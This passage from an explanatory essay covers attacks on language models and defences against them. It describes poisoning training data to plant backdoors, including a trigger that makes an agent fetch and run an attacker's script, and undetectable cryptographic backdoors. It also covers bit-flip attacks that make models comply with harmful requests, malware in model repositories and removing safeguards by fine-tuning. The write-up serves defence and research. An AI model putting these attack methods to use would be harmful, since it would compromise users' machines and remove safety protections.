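- A crawler such as Common Crawl collects the pages, and data curators filter them. Either could add or alter text, as could someone who breaks into their storage.
- The developer trains a base model on this text, which is called pretraining. Its staff choose the code, the settings and the random numbers that training starts from.
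- In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant or agent with the help of examples and ratings, some of them from outside contractors.
- Other people fine-tune, shrink or convert the published model and upload their own versions to a hub such as Hugging Face.
- The hub's staff, or anyone who steals a publisher's password, can swap the file. A stranger can also upload a different file under a similar name.

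In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and outside models it relies on.

### Getting poisoned text past the filters

Data poisoning means putting examples into the training data to change what the model learns. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only on certain inputs, because a model that misbehaved all the time would fail its tests.

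The text first has to reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a web page would get that far. They posted nothing online. Instead they replaced comments in saved copies of real pages and ran standard data-cleaning software on the result. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. The planted comment survived conversion to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the surviving pages passed the filters for format, language and quality:

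0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of success. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training set. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final data would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. If the attacker picks only pages that have comments and that the crawler visits, about 6,300 comments should be enough.

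Some datasets are easier to poison because they contain only web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. An attacker who buys an expired domain on the list can choose what later users download from it. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of the image dataset LAION-400M this way for about $60.

### From 250 documents to half a million

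In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model can stay nearly constant as the model and its training data grow (Souly, Rando et al., *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

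The attack didn't work reliably on any model with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at all four sizes, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Poisoning 0.1% of that data, a share earlier work had assumed, would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

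The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to stop refusing harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

However, gibberish is mostly a nuisance. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also thinks that attackers find it harder to get any text into the training data than to add more documents. Gibberish may be especially hard to get into the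 data because some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed this kind of poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned web text, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that type commands. The backdoor made an agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it, so the attacker could change the script at any time. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur in a user's own request. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking technical documents, such as notes on a software change, rather than imitated conversations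 with an agent. These documents described the command as the normal procedure for such paths.

With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest agent produced the command for 92.7% of test requests containing the trigger. Without the trigger it almost never did, and it scored as well as a clean model on capability tests. The 92.7% needs some care, because Hu and colleagues count a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. An average rate of 8% per attempt could be enough:

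1 − (1 − 0.08)^32 ≈ 0.93.

The attack also required about 500,000 documents, or roughly 13 million well-placed comments at Graf and colleagues' rates. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger (a string of unusual characters), the command appeared for 1.4% of requests in a single training run. So a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, but nobody in these experiments planted a reliable and dangerous one with so few.

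Model size had opposite effects in the two 2026 studies. Hu and colleagues' attack succeeded for 13.1% of requests on their smallest model, 51.9% on the middle one and 92.7% on the largest. Graf and colleagues made models favour one company over a competitor. After fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of this bias, while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. Perhaps fine-tuning corrects a general bias but not a backdoor, because the fine-tuning data include many questions on which the bias shows but never include the backdoor's trigger. All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, so I wouldn't extrapolate either trend.

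A trigger in the user's request is a problem for designs like CaMeL because they trust that request. The model that writes the plan would add the harmful step itself, and only the policy on actions could stop it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Whoever trains a model can do far more than a web commenter who controls a little of the text. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last ones in the requested amount.

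An honest firm would deliver a classifier *h* that outputs 1 or −1. A dishonest firm instead delivers *h̃* and keeps a secret key, which lets it turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x*′ for which *h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell *h̃* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for programs that can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for programs that can read all the weights.

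The black-box version uses digital signatures. The firm signs messages with a secret key, anyone can check the signatures with a public key, and nobody can feasibly forge one. The firm treats each application as a message *m* followed by some spare digits *z*, and builds a check into the classifier:

- If *z* is a valid signature of *m*, give the answer the firm wants.
- Otherwise, give the same answer as *h*.

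The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two classifiers differ. This method works for any classifier. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse (one-way functions), an assumption most of cryptography also needs. But an engineer who inspected the network might notice the signature check.

The white-box version hides the backdoor from that engineer as well, but only in certain simple networks. One type computes

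*h*(*x*) = sign(Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ))),

where ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The trainer draws the *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and learns only the *w*ᵢ. In simplified form, a dishonest trainer picks a secret list *s* and draws the *g*ᵢ so that ⟨*g*ᵢ, *s*⟩ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an application then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the decision.

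Telling these *g*ᵢ from honest random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer encryption standards rely on such problems because they are expected to be hard even for quantum computers. If these problems are hard, the bank can't find the backdoor even with the weights and the training data. The firm can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheat only in its random numbers. The proof doesn't apply to language models, in which training changes every layer.

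The theorem also limits what verifiers can prove about a network's robustness. A sound verifier cannot certify the backdoored version of such a network, because every input has a nearby input that gets the opposite answer. If a fast, sound verifier could certify the honest version, it could therefore be used to detect the backdoor. No such verifier exists for these networks if the lattice assumption holds.

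Goldwasser and colleagues therefore look for defences that work without detection. The bank can control the training by supplying the random numbers and demanding a cryptographic proof that the firm used them and followed the algorithm. Producing that proof takes much more computation than the training alone. This defence also helps only if the bank knows which algorithm to ask for, and many customers hire a firm because they lack that knowledge.

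The bank could instead alter the model after receiving it, for example by training it further. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any network, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The rewritten network gives the same answers and includes a kind of error correction, so changing any single weight has no effect on the output. Gradient descent calculates the change to each weight from the effect of changing that weight alone, so it leaves every weight as it is. The bank might become suspicious when its training has no effect. Whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training is an open question.

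The bank can also use randomised smoothing, which leaves the weights unchanged and neutralises triggers that are small compared with the added noise. But a firm that knows the noise level can design a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison labelled examples can't achieve the same secrecy. If training on some number of examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can train a model to recognise it in the same way. The attacker also can't use poisoning to implant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, such as checking a signature. But the defender needs examples of the trigger and usually has none. The theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it may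 not cover documents that describe the rule outright, like those of Hu and colleagues.

### What detectors find in practice

Reese and colleagues wrote the final report on TrojAI, a backdoor detection programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme's teams tried two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare with, but in large models the backdoor's traces are too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's tests.

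Methods that worked for images often failed for text, and no team could be certain it had removed a backdoor completely. Some clean models also had "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts learned from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these as they would a planted backdoor. According to the report, language models are an unsolved problem because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

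Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) offers a little more hope. It describes a scanner that first prompts a model with the formatting markers of its own chat template, which can make the model repeat fragments of memorised training data, including poisoned examples. The scanner then tests suspicious fragments for signs of a real trigger, which tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output almost fixed. The fragment doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, since part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. Microsoft reports few false alarms on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. However, the scanner needs access to the model's weights and works best when the backdoor always produces the same response, so a backdoor that inserts a different security hole into each program is harder to find.

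*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that doesn't rely on the model having memorised its poisoned training data. When the researchers tried Microsoft's approach on one of their own backdoored models, they found only weak evidence of memorisation. In their method, they train a second model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts. Those prompts don't include the trigger, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to it. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored the ranking, with 1 being perfect. For a backdoor that reacted to enthusiasm about Harry Potter, the ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor with a fixed code word, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17,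 which makes sense because few ordinary prompts resemble a code word. The test was somewhat favourable, since the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

Detection is much easier once the defender knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features of two models separated prompts with a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. A company that downloads a model doesn't know the trigger, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking what the agent does, with sandboxes, lists of permitted commands and human approval for risky steps. These checks work the same way whatever caused the bad command, including a backdoor triggered by the computer the model runs on.

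### Files that run code

An attacker can also use a model file to run code on the computer that loads it. For years, many developers saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine. An attacker can add a call that downloads and runs a program, which can take over the computer as soon as its owner loads the model.

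Safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face, stores a model's weights without executable instructions. The file begins with a table that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. A program that loads the file only has to copy the numbers into memory. This protects the computer, assuming the loading program has no serious bugs, but the weights can still contain a backdoor.

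A safe format doesn't help a user who runs other files from the same download. On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository copied the description of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter model almost word for word, but added instructions to run a script. The script first faked loading a model. It then called a function that was named as a file integrity check but fetched a command from a public website and ran it. On Windows, the last stage was a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets and took screenshots.

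Because the command came from another website, the attackers could change the attack without touching the repository. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two automatically generated patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository. HiddenLayer also found six others, uploaded in April, with a nearly identical script.

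### What a signature proves

Model signing is meant to show users where a file comes from. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a free tool for it, which Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer helped to build. It works with any file format, and NVIDIA already uses the standard in its model catalogue, according to HiddenLayer. With the signing service Sigstore, the steps are roughly these:

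1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model. A hash is a short number that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one bit of the file.
2. The publisher logs in to an account, such as a company email account. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account, and the publisher signs the list of hashes with the key.
3. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where publishers can look for signatures they didn't make.
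4. The user downloads the model and its signature and enters the identity she expects. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows, the check needs both this identity and the login provider that vouches for it. The software recomputes the hashes and checks that the right account signed them.

If the check succeeds, the user knows that somebody with access to that account signed exactly these files. She doesn't know whether they are safe. The people behind Open-OSS could have signed their repository, and the signature would have been valid. It would have helped only a user who asked whether OpenAI had signed the files, and only if OpenAI signs its models. Similarly, a developer who unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents can sign the result in good faith. (Signatures can also reveal changes to the weights after release.)

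A provenance record adds information about how the file was made. Google (2023) proposed adapting SLSA, a framework for such records in ordinary software, for AI models. The computer that runs the training writes and signs a statement containing its own identity and the hashes of the finished model and of the data, code and base model it used. If somebody else shrinks the model, their computer writes another statement that includes the original's hash. A user can follow these statements back to the training data if every step has one.

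Tamper-proof records of a model's history and training data are still uncommon. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that Sigstore's signatures cover the model file but not the origin of its training data, and that CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for recording a model's history, don't verify that history cryptographically. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry coalition CoSAI, treats signing as a step towards tamper-proof records.

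A complete record of training data shows which data went into a model but doesn't show that the data was clean. It is most useful after someone discovers that a dataset was poisoned, because developers can then use it to find the models trained on that dataset. To rule out Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoor, the record would also have to show where the random numbers used in training came from and that the trainer didn't choose them.

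### Thompson's compiler

Programmers have known a version of this problem since 1984, when Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described it in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns readable source code into a program the machine can run. Thompson explained how to hide a backdoor in one:

1. Change the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
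2. Change it again so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both changes.
3. Compile this version once, then delete both changes from the source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program now contains nothing suspicious, but the installed compiler still adds the backdoor to both when it compiles them. Thompson concluded: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

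A model's weights are like Thompson's compiled program, because reading the training code doesn't reveal what they will do. But weights are harder to check than a compiler. A programmer can check a suspect compiler by rebuilding it from its source code with the help of a second, independent compiler and confirming that the result matches bit for bit. The equivalent check for a model is to repeat the whole training run and get the same weights. This takes as much computation as the original training and requires the publisher to release all the data, code and random numbers. The weights can still differ if the computers add numbers in a different order. Even if they match, the training data may be poisoned, since the poison would affect both copies equally.

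## Protecting weights from theft, corruption and unwanted modification

A signature lets a user detect changes to a model file, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the file. It also can't protect the weights once a server has loaded them into memory, or stop someone who downloads a model from training it further.

Theft matters most for closed models, whose developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send text to the model. Thieves who get the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. They can also remove most of the safeguards inside the model, as Google DeepMind (2025) points out. The cost of training makes theft attractive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent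 per thousand tokens. By RAND's count, a leading model has already leaked irretrievably at least once, and perhaps twice.

### Five levels of protection against theft

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessed passwords to bribes and armed break-ins. One involves a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

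| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets indiscriminately | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A narrow software interface to the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
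| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation except for production use, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much a state wants the weights. The top states can carry out more than a hundred standard operations a year, but they give top priority to only a handful.

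An organisation can't make up for weak security in one place by spending more on it elsewhere. A well-guarded data centre is little help if a researcher has another copy of the weights on a laptop. This still happens sometimes, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable, and its experts disagreed about what the top levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore better read as goals than as tested standards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for SL5. It draws on US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence and for equipment that leaks radio signals.

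### What the laboratories say they meet

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a programme to protect weights against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The programme doesn't cover states that specifically target the company, roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

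That definition depends little on sophistication, so an angry engineer with routine access would meet it, although RAND expects SL3 to stop disgruntled employees. Until May 2025, Anthropic's exclusion was narrower and explicitly covered only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concedes in that report that no frontier developer can yet stop state attackers and sophisticated insiders.

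*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in April 2026, requires "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. It describes this level as RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. An earlier version required SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. These requirements don't establish which attacks Google's data centres would withstand.

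OpenAI tightened its protection of weights around GPT-6 Astra, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the model's new "Critical" rating to its ability, with the right tools, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This ability makes theft of the weights more serious, because the thief could use the model to commit further thefts.

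### What a limit on outgoing data buys

Weights are larger than most secrets, which makes them harder to steal. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a rival can learn a research idea from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, so a thief has to copy the weights, and a developer can slow the copying by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. Anthropic listed such limits among its protections in May 2025.

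Kimi K2's trillion parameters take up about one terabyte at one byte each. If only one gigabyte a day can leave, copying them takes

1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per day = 1,000 days,

or about two years and nine months.

Thieves can cut the transfer time to 500 days by rounding each weight to four bits before sending it, because a stolen model has to work but need not be an exact copy. If the limit applies to each machine separately and they control ten machines, they need only 50 days. The delay also helps only if somebody notices the intrusion, and RAND reports that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years.

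The limit can't be lower than the legitimate traffic either. Suppose a service answers ten million requests a day, with 1,000 tokens per answer and about four bytes per token. It sends out 40 gigabytes a day, so a one-gigabyte limit would shut it down. With a 40-gigabyte limit, a thief who could use the whole connection would take 25 days to steal the terabyte. A thief who could hide data in only 1% of the traffic would take 2,500 days. The protection depends on how well the developer can tell answers from everything else, which may be why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and nearly free, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

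Someone can also copy much of a model's ability without taking any weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and they improve the other model at risky tasks such as hacking. At 10,000 tokens each, the transcripts would total 0.4 gigabytes, which could be sent out in half a day under the one-gigabyte limit. Anthropic shortens or paraphrases some of the model's reasoning to make the transcripts less useful, but describes this defence as "not yet highly robust". The commentary adds that as developers close such routes, stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive.

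Insiders may not need the network to steal weights, because a thumb-sized drive can hold a terabyte. An administrator may also be able to raise the limit on how much data can leave over the network.

In early April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its systems. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, so a thief has fewer accounts to steal and fewer employees to bribe. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound connections except those engineers have permitted, which is safer than trying to list every route a thief might take. Internal services must verify each other's identity, and the company retired some services they had shared. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets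 by early summer.

A harder step is to disconnect the weights from the internet entirely. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap reported in October 2026 that the company had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to learn how much isolation would reduce productivity. In May the company had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but it now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. Its target date for the wider hardening is July 1, 2027. The roadmap also considers it plausible that Anthropic's systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the company may have the weights most worth stealing before these defences are in place.

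### Confidential computing

A server has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls that server can usually read its memory. Confidential computing is meant to block that access. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step, though it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

Suppose a developer rents servers in somebody else's data centre and wants only its own inference program to see the weights. In simplified form:

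1. The chipmaker builds a secret signing key into each processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The data centre starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the host's software and administrators can't read.
3. The processor computes a hash of the software loaded into the virtual machine.
4. The developer's key server sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing that number, the hash and a public key that belongs to the virtual machine. Producing this signed report is called attestation.
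5. The key server checks the signature and the certificate. The random number shows that the report is new, and the hash shows whether the virtual machine is running the approved program.
6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the key to the weights so that only this virtual machine can read it. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

Graphics processors need the same protection. Nvidia's newer ones can produce their own attestation and exchange encrypted data with the virtual machine. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found that these protections slowed typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 by less than 7%.

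The developer no longer has to trust the host's operating system or its administrators, but must still trust the chipmaker, the processor's firmware, the key server and the approved program. Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is correct. If the inference code has a bug that lets a customer read its memory, the hash will still match and the weights can leak.

In October 2025 researchers published three attacks on the hardware: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three place a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM's board cost about $50, and the equipment for TEE.fail less than $1,000. The data crossing the TEE.fail board is encrypted, but the processor always encrypts the same value at the same address in the same way. By watching for repeated values, the researchers recovered secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD servers,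 in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. They also showed that an attacker could use such keys to undermine Nvidia's protection.

An attacker with an attestation key can sign the approved program's hash while running a different, unprotected program. The key server can't detect the substitution at step 5, so it sends the decryption key for the weights. Compromising one processor can be enough for this attack. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside their threat models.

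Confidential computing helps against intruders who break in over the network, but much less against a data-centre worker who has time alone with a server. A developer can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from a list of processors in guarded buildings. RAND's SL4 combines confidential computing with more guards, logs of all physical access and a ban on devices near the equipment. Anthropic's October prototype didn't include matching physical controls, but the company added the physical security of data centres to its goals in the same update.

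### Flipped bits and faulty arithmetic

Weights can also change in memory without anyone stealing them. Memory chips store bits as tiny electric charges, which radiation, wear or interference can alter. The damage depends on the bit. If a server stores a weight of 0.37 in the BF16 format, flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.002. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent multiplies it by 2^128:

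0.37 × 2^128 ≈ 1.3 × 10^38.

One such number can outweigh everything else in a layer. In a 4-bit integer format, a bit flip can change a weight by at most about half the format's range, but each block of weights usually shares a scaling factor that is more fragile.

An attacker can sometimes flip bits on purpose. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated this on an Nvidia A6000 graphics processor, where one well-placed flip reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. The attacker has to run a program on the same graphics processor as the victim, which some cloud services allow.

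*PrisonBreak*, by Coalson and colleagues, describes an attack that is harder to notice than one that ruins a classifier. It makes language models with billions of parameters comply with harmful requests by flipping fewer than 25 chosen bits, and in some cases only five. The attacker needs to know the weights to choose the bits, but the weights of downloadable models are public. A signature check before loading wouldn't detect the change, because the attack flips bits in memory and leaves the file on disk unchanged.

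The usual defence is error-correcting memory. A common scheme adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5% more memory. Seven of the check bits have 2^7 = 128 possible patterns, enough to show either that there is no error or which of the 71 bits is wrong. The eighth lets the memory detect two errors but not correct them. Three or more errors may go undetected. On the A6000, which uses a different arrangement, turning on error correction takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows inference by up to 10%.

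Error-correcting memory doesn't protect against a processor that calculates incorrectly. Some chips have defects that occasionally cause such errors without raising an alarm. Meta's report on training Llama 3 counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 graphics processors, and attributed six of them to these silent errors. In its first Gemini report, Google said it expected them to affect training every week or two. Both figures can include only errors that someone noticed or could estimate.

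*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared faulty machines from Amazon's data centres with healthy ones doing the same training. The errors in individual steps were mostly small, but the models could still end up with different weights, and on some machines the training loss spiked.

Engineers can catch many of these errors without doing the whole calculation twice. To check a matrix product *C* = *AB*, let *e* be a row of ones, so that *eA* adds up the columns of *A*. If the product is right, then

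(*eA*)*B* = *eC*.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the multiplication takes 4,096³ steps, but the check takes only a few times 4,096². Rounding in floating-point arithmetic means the two sides rarely match exactly, so the engineer has to allow a small difference, and the check will miss any error smaller than that.

Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a production server's outputs come from a specific set of weights, which could expose a swapped model or a hardware fault. While building it, the company began signing the tokens that pass between its internal systems, and the signatures have caught one rare, harmless fault.

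### Why further training removes safeguards

People who lawfully download a model can change it as they like, and there are good reasons to let them. An email company might train the model on its past correspondence to match its house style. Downloading a model also lets a hospital or bank keep its data on its own machines, although the developer then has less ability to monitor misuse, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA notes.

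Each step of training changes the weights θ to reduce the error *L* on the current examples:

θ_new = θ − η∇*L*(θ),

where η sets the size of the step. If *L* measures only how well the model imitates the company's emails, nothing in this formula preserves what the model learned about refusing harmful requests. The refusals may weaken even though nobody intended it, and someone who wants to remove them can choose examples for that purpose.

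Safety training is especially easy to undo because it mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes research that compares the effect of this training to a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Further training can remove the wrapper without teaching the model anything dangerous.

Tamper-resistant training tries to make this harder by anticipating it. In a method called TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack fails. Roughly, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

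*L*_keep(θ) + λ·*L*_resist(*A*(θ)),

where *A*(θ) is the model after the attack. The first term preserves ordinary abilities, the second penalises harmful ones that the attack brings back, and λ sets the balance. TAR's developers reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of retraining. O'Brien and colleagues report that in later tests by others it struggled to resist retraining and made the models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. An attacker doesn't have to use any of the attacks that the developer simulated.

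In another method, circuit breaking, the developer trains the model to keep its usual internal activity on harmless text but to replace it with unrelated activity on harmful text. In earlier tests, it was the most resistant of the methods applied after pretraining. But O'Brien and colleagues found that it quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a user could disable it by accident.

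### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues instead tried removing the dangerous material from the pretraining data, so that an attacker would have little to recover. They tested this with harmless biology questions that stand in for bioweapons knowledge.

Their filter has two stages. A simple program flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, and lets the rest through, about 91% of documents. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and decides which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, using 550 billion tokens for each.

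Always picking the longest answer to the original multiple-choice questions scored 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested whether a model assigned the right answer the highest probability when the alternatives weren't shown. On the second test, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

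The researchers then trained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the older safeguards. Training on Wikipedia had no effect on their knowledge of the dangerous topics.

But the filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a relevant passage. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology, but this often made it better at the test questions.

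Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or obedience almost anywhere. If so, filtering could keep an email agent from knowing how to grow a pathogen, but not from sending out the customer list, which takes only the skills it needs for its job.

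Two later studies suggest ways to improve the method. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens about medicine, which did less damage to related knowledge than removing whole documents. Filtering worked better on larger models, and the largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as unfiltered ones trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) lets a model learn the unwanted topic but confines it to certain weights, which the developer then deletes. Recovering the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common method for removing knowledge from a trained model. Both studies used models smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, which were themselves far smaller than leading models.

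### Relying on these methods for downloadable models

The best argument for filtering training data is that the protection it gives is in the weights themselves, where it has to be because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Ordinary retraining doesn't seem to undo this protection by accident. It would also remain if somebody stole a closed model, while the developer's input filters and monitoring would not. The developer of a closed model could still give trusted biologists access to the missing knowledge through a separate database.

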